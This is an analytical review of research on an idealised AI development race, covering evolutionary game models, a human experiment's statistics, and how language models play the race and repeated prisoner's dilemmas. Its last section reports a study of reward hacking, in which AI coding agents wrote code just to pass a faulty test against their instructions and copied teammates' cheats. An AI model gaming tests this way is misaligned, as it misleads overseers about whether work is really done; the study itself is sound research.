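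Win-stay, lose-shift probably would not help in the race. In a prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection gives both players a low payoff, which prompts them to change. But in a round of the race, mutual Unsafe play yields twice the payoff of mutual Safe play, so a company that judged its moves by their immediate payoff would have no reason to stop.

### The choice of strategies matters

The results also depend on which strategies the modeller includes. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, object to the standard set of constant defection, constant cooperation and tit-for-tat because two of the three are cooperative. When selection is weak, that alone makes cooperation look common. They recommend including every strategy that needs the same amount of memory. When they did this for strategies that depend on the opponent's last move, cooperation still evolved,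 though the three-strategy model had overestimated it modestly but noticeably.

The objection also applies to the set of AS, AU and CS. If selection strength were zero, payoffs would have no effect, but the population would still spend two thirds of its time in a safe state. Fernández Domingos and Han later made the set more balanced for the experimental race by adding CAS, which opens with Unsafe.

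The models also usually assume that when a company mutates, meaning it tries something new, it is equally likely to pick any other strategy. But a company that skips all its tests might be more likely to bring back a few than to start matching its rival's behaviour move by move. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, replaced the usual assumption with other reasonable ones in two well-known models, one about reciprocity in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation fell in both.

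### When reciprocity lasts

*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, August 2026) suggests that long spells of defection result partly from small populations and rare mutations. It reports simulations of direct reciprocity, meaning reciprocity between individuals who meet repeatedly, in populations of up to 100,000 players. As in the race model, players copied each other by the Fermi rule, but they had far more strategies to choose from. Each strategy specified the probability of cooperating after every possible outcome of the last round or the last two rounds.

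With 100 players and one mutation per 10,000 updates, populations stayed at low payoffs in many prisoner's dilemmas. With 1,000 players and one mutation per 100 updates, they reached the highest possible payoff in every prisoner's dilemma that Nowak tested, even when players remembered only one round. In games where a player gives up some payoff to benefit another, populations of at least 1,000 sustained high levels of cooperation even when the giver lost 99.7% of what the other player gained.

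Nowak explains this by how long each phase of the cycle lasts. Defection ends when a mutation produces something like tit-for-tat, so more frequent mutations shorten the defection phase. Cooperation usually ends when the reciprocators drift towards leniency and defectors can exploit them. In a population of 100, more frequent mutations make this happen sooner too. In a population of 500 or 1,000, they maintain a diverse mix of reciprocal strategies, which slows the drift. Too many mutations overwhelm selection and destroy cooperation in populations of any size.

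In the simulations with 1,000 players and strong selection, the population spent nearly all its time cooperating when between 0.5% and 5% of updates were mutations. When mutations made up less than 0.01% of updates, it spent more time defecting than cooperating.

This casts some doubt on the race model, which assumes a population of 100 companies and vanishingly rare mutations, the conditions under which Nowak found the least cooperation. In larger populations with more frequent mutations, CS might last longer than the 2019 calculations imply. But there are far fewer than 100 leading AI companies, so the small population may be more realistic.

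A population can reach the highest payoff and still be unsafe. In all of Nowak's games, mutual cooperation has a higher payoff than mutual defection, but in a single round of the race, the payoff is higher when both companies play Unsafe than when both play Safe. The round payoffs therefore fit his framework only if Unsafe takes the place of cooperation. They then form what he calls a Harmony game, in which cooperating is the better move whatever the other player does. In that game, his large populations reliably settle on the move with the highest payoff. For the race, that move is Unsafe, unless companies count the risk of a setback in the payoffs they compare when deciding whom to copy.

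## An experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han ran their race with people, and both of the hypotheses they had preregistered, or publicly recorded before collecting any data, failed. The first was that people would play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 0.9 than at 0.6. The second was that a person's general taste for risk would predict how often they played Unsafe.

The findings about reciprocity come from exploratory analyses that the two researchers ran after these results. Such findings are weaker evidence than successful predictions, because anyone who looks at data in enough ways will find some patterns that arose by chance.

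### Setup and stakes

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. To measure their taste for risk, each person first chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. Those who passed a comprehension test then played a single race against a randomly chosen partner.

The stakes were small. Everyone received £2 for taking part, and 100 points were worth another £2. The prize for winning was therefore £2, and the immediate gain from playing Unsafe instead of Safe was about 3p.

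Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time. The main analysis covers 338 people and the 2,888 decisions they made from round 2 onwards.

### How often people played Unsafe

The last column of this table gives the calculated setback risk of a winner who played Unsafe at exactly the average rate.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe moves | Winner's setback risk |
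|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97 | 64.0% | 6% |
| 0.6 | 105 | 55.8% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 136 | 56.4% | 51% |

Raising the maximum risk from 0.6 to 0.9 made almost no difference to how people played. Among the four simple strategies, the equilibrium switches from constant Unsafe play to constant Safe play in this range. People instead kept playing Unsafe more than half the time, even though a typical winner then had about an even chance of losing everything. Inexperience may partly explain this, since participants played only one race, whereas people in prisoner's dilemma experiments usually play many games and can learn from them.

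People played Unsafe about 8 percentage points more often at a maximum risk of 0.1 than at the other two levels. A figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the averages clearly show this one. Both differences have *p*-values of 0.049, just below the 0.05 threshold researchers usually use for statistical significance. A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect.

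The evidence that the lower risk caused the difference is weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 0.1 treatment after seeing the results of the first two, and they ran the three treatments on different dates, so participants were not randomly assigned to a risk level. South Africans made up 69% of the participants at 0.1, 23% at 0.6 and 43% at 0.9. In regressions that control for nationality, sex, age and taste for risk, the differences between risk levels are no longer significant. Nationality did not significantly predict Unsafe play either, so the different mix of countries may not be the explanation.

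The gambles predicted nothing. People who chose riskier gambles played Unsafe slightly less often, but the difference was well within what chance could produce.

### Responses to the rival's last move

Fernández Domingos and Han studied reciprocity with a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an Unsafe move change with each factor while the other factors stay the same. The odds are the probability of an Unsafe move divided by the probability of any other move, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and a 75% chance is odds of 3.

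In their fullest model, the coefficient on the rival's last move is 0.607, with a *p*-value of 0.002. Raising *e* to that power gives 1.83, so the odds of an Unsafe move were 83% higher after the rival had played Unsafe. A person with a 50% chance of playing Unsafe after a rival's Safe move would have a 65% chance after an Unsafe one. The 95% confidence interval for that 65%, based on the standard error, is 56% to 73%.

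That figure applies to someone who has just played Safe and is about level with the rival. In the model, the response can vary with the person's own last move and the gap between the players. The next table converts the model's coefficients into probabilities of playing Unsafe, assuming a 50% chance for someone who is level after both played Safe.

| Last round | One step behind | Level | One step ahead |
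|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 57% | 50% | 43% |
| Only the rival Unsafe | 66% | 65% | 63% |
| Only the person Unsafe | 41% | 45% | 49% |
| Both Unsafe | 65% | 69% | 73% |

The 50% starting point is an assumption, but it fits the data. Two people who followed the middle column would play Unsafe 59% of the time in the long run, and participants played it 58% of the time.

The middle column looks like a weak form of copying. A CS or CAS player would play Unsafe 0% of the time after a rival's Safe move and 100% of the time after an Unsafe one, whereas these people went from about 50% to 65% or from 45% to 69%. Mutual Unsafe play would not last long at these rates. If each player has a 69% chance of playing Unsafe again, both do so 48% of the time, and the average run lasts about two rounds.

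These are averages, though, so some pairs may have been in a real lock-in while others barely responded to each other. People who opened with Unsafe also tended to play it more later. Their odds of doing so were about 24% higher in the full model, although this estimate falls just short of statistical significance.

### Did falling behind make people less safe?

The first row of the table supports the claim in the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. After both players had chosen Safe, a person one step behind was more likely to play Unsafe (57%) than a person one step ahead (43%). The *p*-value is 0.048, but it rises to 0.113 if the model leaves out the person's first move.

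When only the rival had just played Unsafe, people who were ahead were again less likely to play Unsafe, but the difference was very small. After their own Unsafe move, people who were ahead were more likely to play Unsafe again. The paper does not test each row separately, but it finds that the effect of position depends significantly on the person's own last move (*p* = 0.011). In a simpler model with one position effect for all histories, being ahead is associated with slightly more Unsafe play, though the estimate is not significant.

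The title claims more than the regressions support, because they link falling behind to Unsafe play mainly when both players have just played Safe.

The catch-up response could still be stronger than estimated. A person who is ahead must have played Unsafe more often than the rival, so people who habitually play Unsafe will often be ahead, which can hide a tendency to play Unsafe when behind. When Fernández Domingos and Han added each person's first move to the model as a rough measure of habit, the estimated catch-up response after mutual Safe play became about a quarter larger.

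The same feature of the race undermines another comparison in the paper, which finds that winners played Unsafe more often than losers and that the two rates were correlated within pairs. Winners had more Unsafe moves by definition, and the correlation would be positive even if players didn't respond to their opponents. If two people each pick a random number between 0 and 1, the larger and smaller numbers have a correlation of 0.5 across many pairs, because the larger number can't be below the smaller one.

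### Head starts in patent-race experiments

Kassab and Xie avoided this problem by assigning head starts in their laboratory patent race and had each participant play as both leader and follower. Across 470 races with 94 people, those who started ahead won about 95% of the time.

Players chose how much effort to invest in each round, from 0 to 2. The ranges below cover their long and short races.

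| Position at the start of the round | Average effort |
|---|---|
| Behind | 0.84 to 0.96 |
| Ahead | 1.47 to 1.54 |
| Level | 1.65 to 1.76 |

Followers invested the least instead of investing more to catch up, though Zizzo's test of the Harris and Vickers model gave more mixed results.

Both results are consistent with a catch-up response in the race between Safe and Unsafe. A discouraged player in that race saves money by playing Unsafe, not by investing less, so a follower can play Unsafe either because it hopes to catch up or because it is discouraged.

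Kassab and Xie also describe an experiment by Silipo (2005) that let players do research jointly. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate at first than players who started with a gap between them, but their cooperation broke down as they approached the finish. Comparing Unsafe rates before and after round 5, when the race can first end, would show whether something similar happens in the race.

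### Reciprocity or habit?

Habit can distort the estimate of reciprocity as well as the estimate of the catch-up response. Random matching removes one source of error, because habitual Unsafe players meet each other no more often than they would by chance. But the regression also compares people at the same position, which can make them appear to be copying when they are not.

In a made-up example, nobody responds to their rival. Half of the people play Unsafe 80% of the time, and the other half play it 40% of the time. One person played Safe in round 2 and is now level with their rival.

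- If the rival played Unsafe in round 2, the person must have played Unsafe in round 1, or they would not be level.
- If the rival played Safe in round 2, the person could have opened with either move.

More of the people in the first situation are habitual Unsafe players, so people in that situation play Unsafe 56% of the time in round 3, compared with 50% in the second. A researcher could mistake this difference for a response to the rival.

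Controlling for the first move removes the error in round 3 but not in later rounds. In the real data, this control lowered the coefficient on the rival's move only from 0.640 to 0.607. This suggests the bias is modest, although a single opening move is a crude measure of habit.

The larger concern is that the preregistered regression gives different results from the main regression. Unlike the main regression, it allows each pair to have its own baseline rate of Unsafe play. The table shows how much each history multiplies the odds of an Unsafe move, compared with mutual Safe play, for people who are about level in the race.

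| Last round | Main regression | Preregistered regression |
|---|---|---|
| Only the rival Unsafe | 1.83 | 1.33 |
| Only the person Unsafe | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Both Unsafe | 2.26 | 0.97 |

In the preregistered regression, a rival's Unsafe move raises a 50% chance that a person plays Unsafe to only 57% (*p* = 0.057), while the person's own Unsafe move lowers a 50% chance to 35%. The paper's supplement describes the person's own last move as the most robust predictor in both regressions. However, that predictor is not significant in the main regression, and the supplement does not mention that its effect is negative in the preregistered one.

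The last row matters most for lock-in. In the main regression, people were much more likely to play Unsafe after mutual Unsafe play than after mutual Safe play, but in the preregistered regression they were about equally likely to play it after either. One possible reason is that people spread out their Unsafe moves to limit their setback risk.

Neither regression is clearly the right one. If two people draw each other into frequent Unsafe play, the preregistered regression counts part of their reciprocity as a high baseline for the pair. The main regression can instead count lasting differences between people as responses to the last round. The true effect of a rival's Unsafe move may well lie between the two estimates, which put the increase in the chance of an Unsafe response at 7 to 15 percentage points from a 50% base. The evidence for lock-in is weaker because it depends on which regression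 one uses.

Both regressions also leave most behaviour unexplained. The main one has a pseudo-*R*² of 0.040, where 0 means a model predicts no better than the overall average and the paper cites 0.2 to 0.4 as an excellent fit. A version that omits both the last round's moves and the gap reaches only 0.009. History therefore predicts behaviour better than risk levels and personal characteristics do, but does not predict individual choices well.

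### Do people play tit-for-tat?

Fernández Domingos and Han argue that their result fits earlier research on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where strategies like tit-for-tat are common. Rossetti and Hilbe (2023) reviewed that research in *Direct reciprocity among humans* and found that the most common strategies seem to be variants of tit-for-tat, constant defection, and grim, which cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects. Few people seem to use win-stay, lose-shift, although evolutionary simulations often favour it.

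Such strategies can produce identical records, as AU and CAS can in the race. If two people cooperate in every round, each could be using tit-for-tat, grim or unconditional cooperation.

*Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Backhaus and Breitmoser, 2022) questions whether people play tit-for-tat at all. It reanalyses 12 experiments with more than 1,900 people and almost 145,000 decisions. The table shows the share of people who defected after each outcome in the first halves of the sessions. It also repeats the race estimates for players who are level, which assume a 50% chance after mutual Safe play.

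| Last round | Defected in the prisoner's dilemma | Played Unsafe in the race | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated or played Safe | 6% | 50% | 0% |
| Only the rival defected or played Unsafe | 70% | 65% | 100% |
| Only the person defected or played Unsafe | 68% | 45% | 0% |
| Both defected or played Unsafe | 94% | 69% | 100% |

Tit-for-tat players would respond in opposite ways to the second and third outcomes, but people in the prisoner's dilemma experiments responded to both almost identically. *Cooperation, but No Reciprocity* (Breitmoser, 2015) named this pattern "semi-grim": people cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection, and otherwise choose more or less at random.

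An average of about 70% could also come from a mixture of people who each follow a fixed rule. Some economists conclude that constant defection, tit-for-tat and grim account for about 70% of strategies in most experiments. Backhaus and Breitmoser object that this research assumed fixed rules from the start. They compared 1,046 combinations of such rules with a simple mixture of constant defectors and two semi-grim types, and the mixture fitted better. They also looked at people who had at least five rounds in which they cooperated and the other player defected. After such a round, all the usual fixed rules except unconditional cooperation require defection, but only about a quarter of these people made choices that differed significantly from a coin flip.

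People in the race seem closer to tit-for-tat than people in the prisoner's dilemma in one respect, because their rival's last move affected their choice more than their own last move did. But they copied their rival far less consistently, and mutual safety was much less stable than mutual cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, 94% of people cooperated again after both players had cooperated, while only about half of people in the race played Safe again after both had played Safe. This is plausibly because mutual Safe play earns only half as much per round as mutual Unsafe play. The comparison is rough because the prisoner's dilemma figures are simple averages and the race figures come from a regression.

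In the journal version of their study, Backhaus and Breitmoser (2026) conclude that the payoffs and the chance of another round mainly affect how many people belong to each type. The types differ mostly in whether they cooperate at the start, and people's later responses change little. If the same holds in the race, a higher setback risk would mainly affect people's first moves.

### How to test for reciprocity

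An experiment can show whether people respond to a rival's move by letting chance decide that move. For example, the computer can occasionally reverse a player's choice. Rossetti and Hilbe describe prisoner's dilemma experiments in which players know how often such errors happen but cannot tell whether a particular move by the other player was intended.

In the race, researchers could take all the rounds in which a player chose Safe and compare the rival's next move when the choice went through and when the computer changed it to Unsafe. Because the computer changes choices at random, the players' habits and earlier history would be the same on average in both sets of rounds.

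A reversed move also puts the player an extra half step forward, so the rival might be catching up instead of copying. To separate these motives, the computer could sometimes leave a Safe move unchanged but add a bonus half step. Any response to the bonus would be an attempt to catch up. If rivals responded more strongly to an Unsafe move than to the bonus, the difference would be a reaction to the move itself or to its effect on round payoffs.

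The number of participants needed depends on which of the earlier regressions is closer to the truth. If each person makes one decision, a standard rule of thumb gives about 180 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65%, and about 800 per group for a rise from 50% to 57%. People tend to be more forgiving when they know that errors occur, so this design might underestimate reciprocity in races without errors.

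The rival could also be a program, as in *Facing the Grim Truth*, an experiment on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with robot opponents. The program could play Unsafe for several rounds and then Safe for two, which would directly test whether people in mutual Unsafe play switch to Safe when their rival does.

However, people may treat a program differently from a person. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against either a chatbot or another person. When players could chat before every round, tit-for-tat was the most common strategy against a person, at 40%. Against the chatbot, unconditional cooperation was the most common strategy and tit-for-tat was absent. They caution that so many people cooperated throughout that the two strategies are hard to tell apart. Even so, a test with robot rivals might miss reciprocity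 that people would show towards each other.

Researchers can also ask people for a complete plan before the game starts, which shows how they would respond in situations they never reach. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026) uses data from 394 students who chose one of ten strategies before each of 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas. It cites earlier studies in which strategies chosen this way resembled those inferred from ordinary play.

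Backhaus and Breitmoser are more sceptical because committing to one plan for many games spreads the risk across them, which may encourage riskier plans. In an experiment they cite, people who committed to a plan for 20 games cooperated 17% of the time after only the other player had defected, compared with 35% when people chose round by round. Asking for a plan for only one race would reduce this problem.

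None of these designs shows why people copy. *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation* compares how the same person behaves with and without future interaction, and finds that most cooperation in repeated games is strategic. A race experiment could likewise ask players for two moves in each round, one to use if that round is the last and one to use if the race continues. A player who copies an Unsafe move even in the final round cannot be trying to influence the rival's next move.

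Deterrence may not be the main reason people copy a defection. Anwar and Georgalos found that participants who threatened to punish a defection did so only about half the time when the other player defected, although they nearly always kept their promises to cooperate. The motive affects what would end mutual Unsafe play. Someone who plays Unsafe to discourage a rival has a reason to stop once the rival returns to Safe, but someone who does it to keep up may continue until they recover the lost ground.

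## How well the evolutionary model describes people and AI agents

After their two hypotheses failed, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model to explain people's behaviour. It works like the 2019 model, in which companies copy each other by the Fermi rule, but it adds CAS to the three older strategies and uses the payoffs of the experimental race. They report that the model reproduces the pattern in their data, but the match is loose and requires selection so weak that payoffs have little influence on whom a company copies.

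### Predictions under strong selection

The reference version has a selection strength of 2, which gives a company an 88% chance of copying another that earns 1 point more. Random strategy changes make up 2% of updates. Under selection this strong, AU is the most common strategy at low risk, CAS becomes the most common at a maximum risk of about 0.2, and CS does at about 0.6. At 0.7, where mutual CS and mutual AU are both equilibria, the population therefore mostly plays CS.

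Pham and colleagues give the Unsafe rates that the reference version predicts.

| Maximum risk | Leading strategy | Predicted Unsafe moves | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | AU | 99.2% | 64% |
| 0.6 | CAS | 98.0% | 56% |
| 0.9 | CS | 1.9% | 56% |

As the risk rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the model's prediction falls by 96 points, but people's behaviour did not change. The prediction at 0.6 is also fragile, because the switch from CAS to CS happens at that risk level.

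### How much the fit proves

To bring the model closer to people's behaviour, Fernández Domingos and Han raised the share of random changes to 5% and found that a selection strength of 0.01 fitted best. At that strength, a company has a 50.2% chance of copying another that earns 1 point more, and a 62% chance of copying one that earns 50 points more. They judged the fit on three numbers, the median Unsafe rate at each risk level.

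All three are easy to get roughly right, because an equal mix of the four strategies already produces 50% Unsafe play. Swapping Safe and Unsafe turns AS into AU and CS into CAS, and vice versa, so the set of strategies stays the same. Every pairing therefore has a mirror image with the moves reversed. For example, CS against AU plays Safe once and then Unsafe, while CAS against AS plays Unsafe once and then Safe. Each pairing and its mirror image together contain as many Safe moves as Unsafe ones, so the average is exactly 50% for any race length.

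Without selection, the model predicts 50% for this at every risk level, missing people's averages by 14, 6 and 6 percentage points. These errors are the baseline for judging any fit.

The fitted model may not do better. Fernández Domingos and Han write that it captures the small difference between the two higher risk levels. But a calculation made for this comparison, using their payoffs, the best-fit settings and a very large population, gives Unsafe rates of about 88%, 64% and 36% as risk rises, which is still much too steep a fall. The same method reproduces the three reference predictions almost exactly, so the discrepancy may arise because the published fit scales the payoffs differently.

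The model passed one modest test. It predicted clearer differences at lower risk levels, which is why the researchers added the 0.1 treatment, and people did play Unsafe somewhat more often in that treatment. However, the lower risk may not have been the cause. The researchers had also added CAS to match earlier participants' behaviour, so the model was bound to resemble people more closely than its predecessor did.

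### What the four strategies cannot produce

The order of moves within a race is a harder test of the model than the average. If both players have just played Safe, neither can be an AU player. AS players always play Safe, and CS and CAS players copy the Safe move they just saw, so both players keep playing Safe until the race ends. By the same reasoning, mutual Unsafe play also continues until the race ends.

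People behaved very differently from the model's players. They played Unsafe about half the time after mutual Safe play, and a typical run of mutual Unsafe play lasted about two rounds. Selection strength and random changes affect how many players use each strategy, but they cannot make any of the four strategies leave mutual Safe or mutual Unsafe play. To match what people did, the model's players would need to make frequent errors in carrying out their strategies, but the model doesn't include such errors.

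The model also has no true catch-up rule. Fernández Domingos and Han use CS and CAS as rough substitutes, with CAS representing players who care more about catching up, but neither strategy responds to how far behind a player is. The model can therefore show that unsafe reciprocity is sometimes advantageous, but it cannot support the claim in the paper's title that falling behind drives unsafe development.

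### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player race, with the same model running both companies. In each round, the model received the rules, the state of the race and the previous moves, and chose Safe or Unsafe. A separate program calculated all the results. The comparison covers 60 sequences of play per model and 340 from people.

| Player | Unsafe moves, rounds 1–5 |
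|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | between 73% and 83% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The AI models responded differently to risk, which can't be seen in the averages. GPT-5-nano rarely played Unsafe at any risk level. Gemini-3-Flash played it in every round at a maximum risk of 0.1, but only 54% of the time at 0.9.

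Claude Opus 5 came closest to an all-or-nothing rule. It played Unsafe almost always at 0.1 and almost never at 0.9. Its average rate of Unsafe play was 33%, so it must also have played Safe nearly all the time at 0.6. It therefore switched to Safe somewhere between 0.1 and 0.6. Two companies maximising their joint earnings would also switch in that range, at about 0.13, where mutual Safe play becomes better for both. The evolutionary model switches much later, at about 0.6.

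Every model except GPT-5.4-nano also had a narrower range of play than people did. A clustering program sorted the sequences into eleven common patterns, and people produced all eleven. Claude Opus 5 used only two, and three mostly safe patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's play. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted no pattern.

This comparison is somewhat lopsided because sixty sequences of play from one model are more like one person playing sixty times than like sixty people. The narrow range would still matter if many competing companies relied on the same model, because they would tend to make the same choice at the same time.

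A sentence in the prompt could change that choice. Pham and colleagues gave some models a description of the company's executive, on a six-step scale from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Going from the most cautious description to the most risk-taking one raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In people, a measured taste for risk predicted almost nothing about how they played. The rates in the table therefore apply to a model with a particular prompt, and a company could get very different behaviour from the same model by changing the prompt.

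### Which models respond to their rival?

Pham and colleagues trained a separate statistical predictor on each population's moves to find out what its players responded to. The inputs were the player's own last move, the rival's last move, the gap, the maximum risk and the round number. They measured how much each input contributed to the predictions. The last column shows how often the predictor was right with Safe and Unsafe moves weighted equally, so 50% is no better than guessing.

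| Player | Largest contribution | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | Rival's last move, 48% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Rival's last move, 51% | 92% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | Rival's last move, 34% | 70% |
| GPT-5-nano | Gap, 44% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Gap, 33% | 53% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Maximum risk, 35% | 81% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Maximum risk, 40% | 81% |

Claude Sonnet 5 is the best candidate for a reciprocating model. GPT-5-nano appears to respond to its position, but this is weak evidence of a catch-up response because it played Unsafe so rarely that its predictor did no better than guessing.

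Claude Opus 5 is missing from the table because its result is misleading. Both copies of the model chose their moves according to the risk level, so each copy's last move indicated which risk level the race had. As a result, the rival's last move contributed 43%, which looks like reciprocity but would also have occurred if the two players had ignored each other.

The same problem could affect any race between two copies of one model. A better test would keep the risk level constant and pair each model with a program that plays Unsafe on a fixed schedule. Any change in the model's play could then only be a response to the program's moves.

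### Three to five players

The 2019 model predicts that safety becomes harder to sustain as the number of competitors grows. Pham and colleagues tested this prediction with two of the models and found no steady rise in Unsafe play.

| Players in the race | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16% | 84% |
| Four | 27% | 87% |
| Five | 22% | 84% |

This is weak evidence against the prediction, because there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, and adding players also changes the payoffs. If everyone plays Safe in a round, each company earns 0.33 with three players, nothing with four, and −0.2 with five. If everyone plays Unsafe, each company earns 1 more, whatever the group size.

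When the prompt did not describe the executive, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20% of the time when leading or tied for the lead, and 33% when alone in last place. When the prompt described a more risk-tolerant executive, the order reversed and leaders played Unsafe more often. Pham and colleagues suspect that this is because players who often choose Unsafe end up in the lead, a problem that also affects the human data. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe at nearly the same rate in every position.

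### Did the models understand the race?

A model can give a valid answer in every round without keeping track of the race. Pham and colleagues tested for this with 685 questions, but only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not among the seven above.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Work out the final result | 53.3% |
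| Reconstruct the current state | 37.0% |
| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

Knowing the rules was not enough for this model to follow the game. Its choices also depended on the story used to present the same race. It never played Unsafe when the story was about technology companies, but did so up to about a third of the time with some other stories.

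Given the audit, sensible-looking moves and correct answers about the rules are not proof that a model is weighing its long-run payoffs. However, the audit does not show that the seven models misunderstood the race. Larger models may keep track of a nine-round game without difficulty, but finding out would require asking them the same questions. Claude Opus 5's switch between risk levels is consistent with understanding the payoffs, but a simple rule such as "play Safe if the risk looks high" would also produce it.

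### Reciprocity in other repeated games

Evidence that language models reciprocate is stronger in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games, most of which lasted ten rounds. The table pools results from ten games about cooperation and shows how often four of the models cooperated after each move by the other player.

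| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 copied its opponent far more consistently than people do. Affonso calls it a strict reciprocator and Gemini 3 Flash a grudge-holder, similar to the grim strategy. These figures can't really distinguish the two types, because tit-for-tat and grim both defect right after a defection and differ only once the opponent cooperates again.

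Affonso also suggests that forgiveness rates of 4% to 9% prevent permanent lock-in. That is true over a long enough game, but if two players each cooperate 4.5% of the time after mutual defection, a run of mutual defection lasts about 11 rounds on average, which is longer than the whole game.

GPT-5 Nano is the most puzzling case because it cooperated least of all 25 models in these games, at 1.5%, yet was the safest model in the race. Defection in the prisoner's dilemma therefore does not predict Unsafe play. The wording may explain this. Affonso labelled the moves with neutral letters, while the race calls them Safe and Unsafe, and a model may avoid a move called Unsafe regardless of its payoff. Running the race on GPT-5 Nano with neutral labels would test this.

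A model's behaviour can also change from one version to the next. Among the smallest OpenAI models, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A company that studied how a rival's AI system retaliates might have to repeat the work after an update.

Reciprocators can also stop cooperating when retaliation is no longer possible. Players in these games knew that round 10 was the last. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round 9 and never in round 10, as one would expect if the threat of retaliation had kept it cooperative. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10. However, Affonso ran only one trial of each pairing for the most advanced models.

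*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model and a rival seller each chose how much to produce, and producing more hurt the other. The researchers controlled the rival's output. When they raised it to 5.625, the model raised its own to 5, although about 4.7 would have earned it the most by the study's profit formula. The extra output slightly reduced the model's profit and hurt its rival. When the researchers cut the rival's output to 2.5, the model went back to 3.75. This is a clear case of retaliation followed by forgiveness, though it comes from a single demonstration.

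Communication seems to make such players more forgiving. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), language models with neutral instructions returned to cooperation after mutual defection 9% of the time without messages and 22% of the time with them. If both players act independently at these rates, the average run of mutual defection falls from about six rounds to between two and three. The game sometimes changed a player's move at random, and honest messages helped by letting the partner recognise these accidents. Agents instructed to deceive defected with or without messages.

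### Tournaments between language models

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) put language models into evolutionary tournaments against tit-for-tat, grim and other classic strategies. Six of the seven tournaments began with two copies of each of twelve players. After each phase, higher-scoring players could gain copies at the expense of the others.

When the chance of a game ending after each round rose from 10% to 75%, Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation rate fell from 85% to 2%, while GPT-4o mini's rose from 88% to 96%. By the end of the 75% tournament, Gemini had 16 of the 24 places. The only other survivor, with eight places, was suspicious tit-for-tat, the prisoner's dilemma version of CAS. When games rarely last more than a round or two, the opening move decides most of the score, which favours a strategy that opens by defecting.

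These are old models, and each tournament ran only once. Cooperation was also common in a different design. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an earlier study in which Willis and colleagues asked language models to write complete strategies, then had those strategies compete. Cooperative strategies dominated under most conditions, but as in the race model, such results depend on which strategies enter the population and in what numbers.

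### Cheating that spreads without retaliation

Bad behaviour can also spread between AI agents that are not rivals and have nothing to retaliate for. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was wrong. An agent could honestly fail that test or report it, or it could cheat by writing code just to pass it, which the instructions forbade. Most of the 17 experiments used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna.

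When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

A teammate's cheat did not harm the agent that saw it, so that agent had nothing to punish. All 84 agents copied the cheat when it appeared in the record as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 did when the same cheat appeared as the agent's own earlier attempt. An agent cannot retaliate against itself, so nearly all of this copying needs an explanation other than retaliation.

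Vaid offers two possible explanations for why agents copied the cheat. The record showed a method that worked, and the label "accepted" suggested that cheating was allowed. Both seem to matter. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so the label had an effect. But many agents copied the cheat even without approval. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

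A CAS company retaliates only until its rival returns to Safe, but an agent that has learned a cheating method from a record can imitate it long after the first cheater has stopped. Retaliation also gives a company a reason not to offend first, because it suffers when others copy its move, whereas a cheating agent loses nothing when its teammates cheat too.

Warnings greatly reduced cheating if they came early. When an unlabelled record showed one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 12 did, and after two warnings, 2 did. But once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

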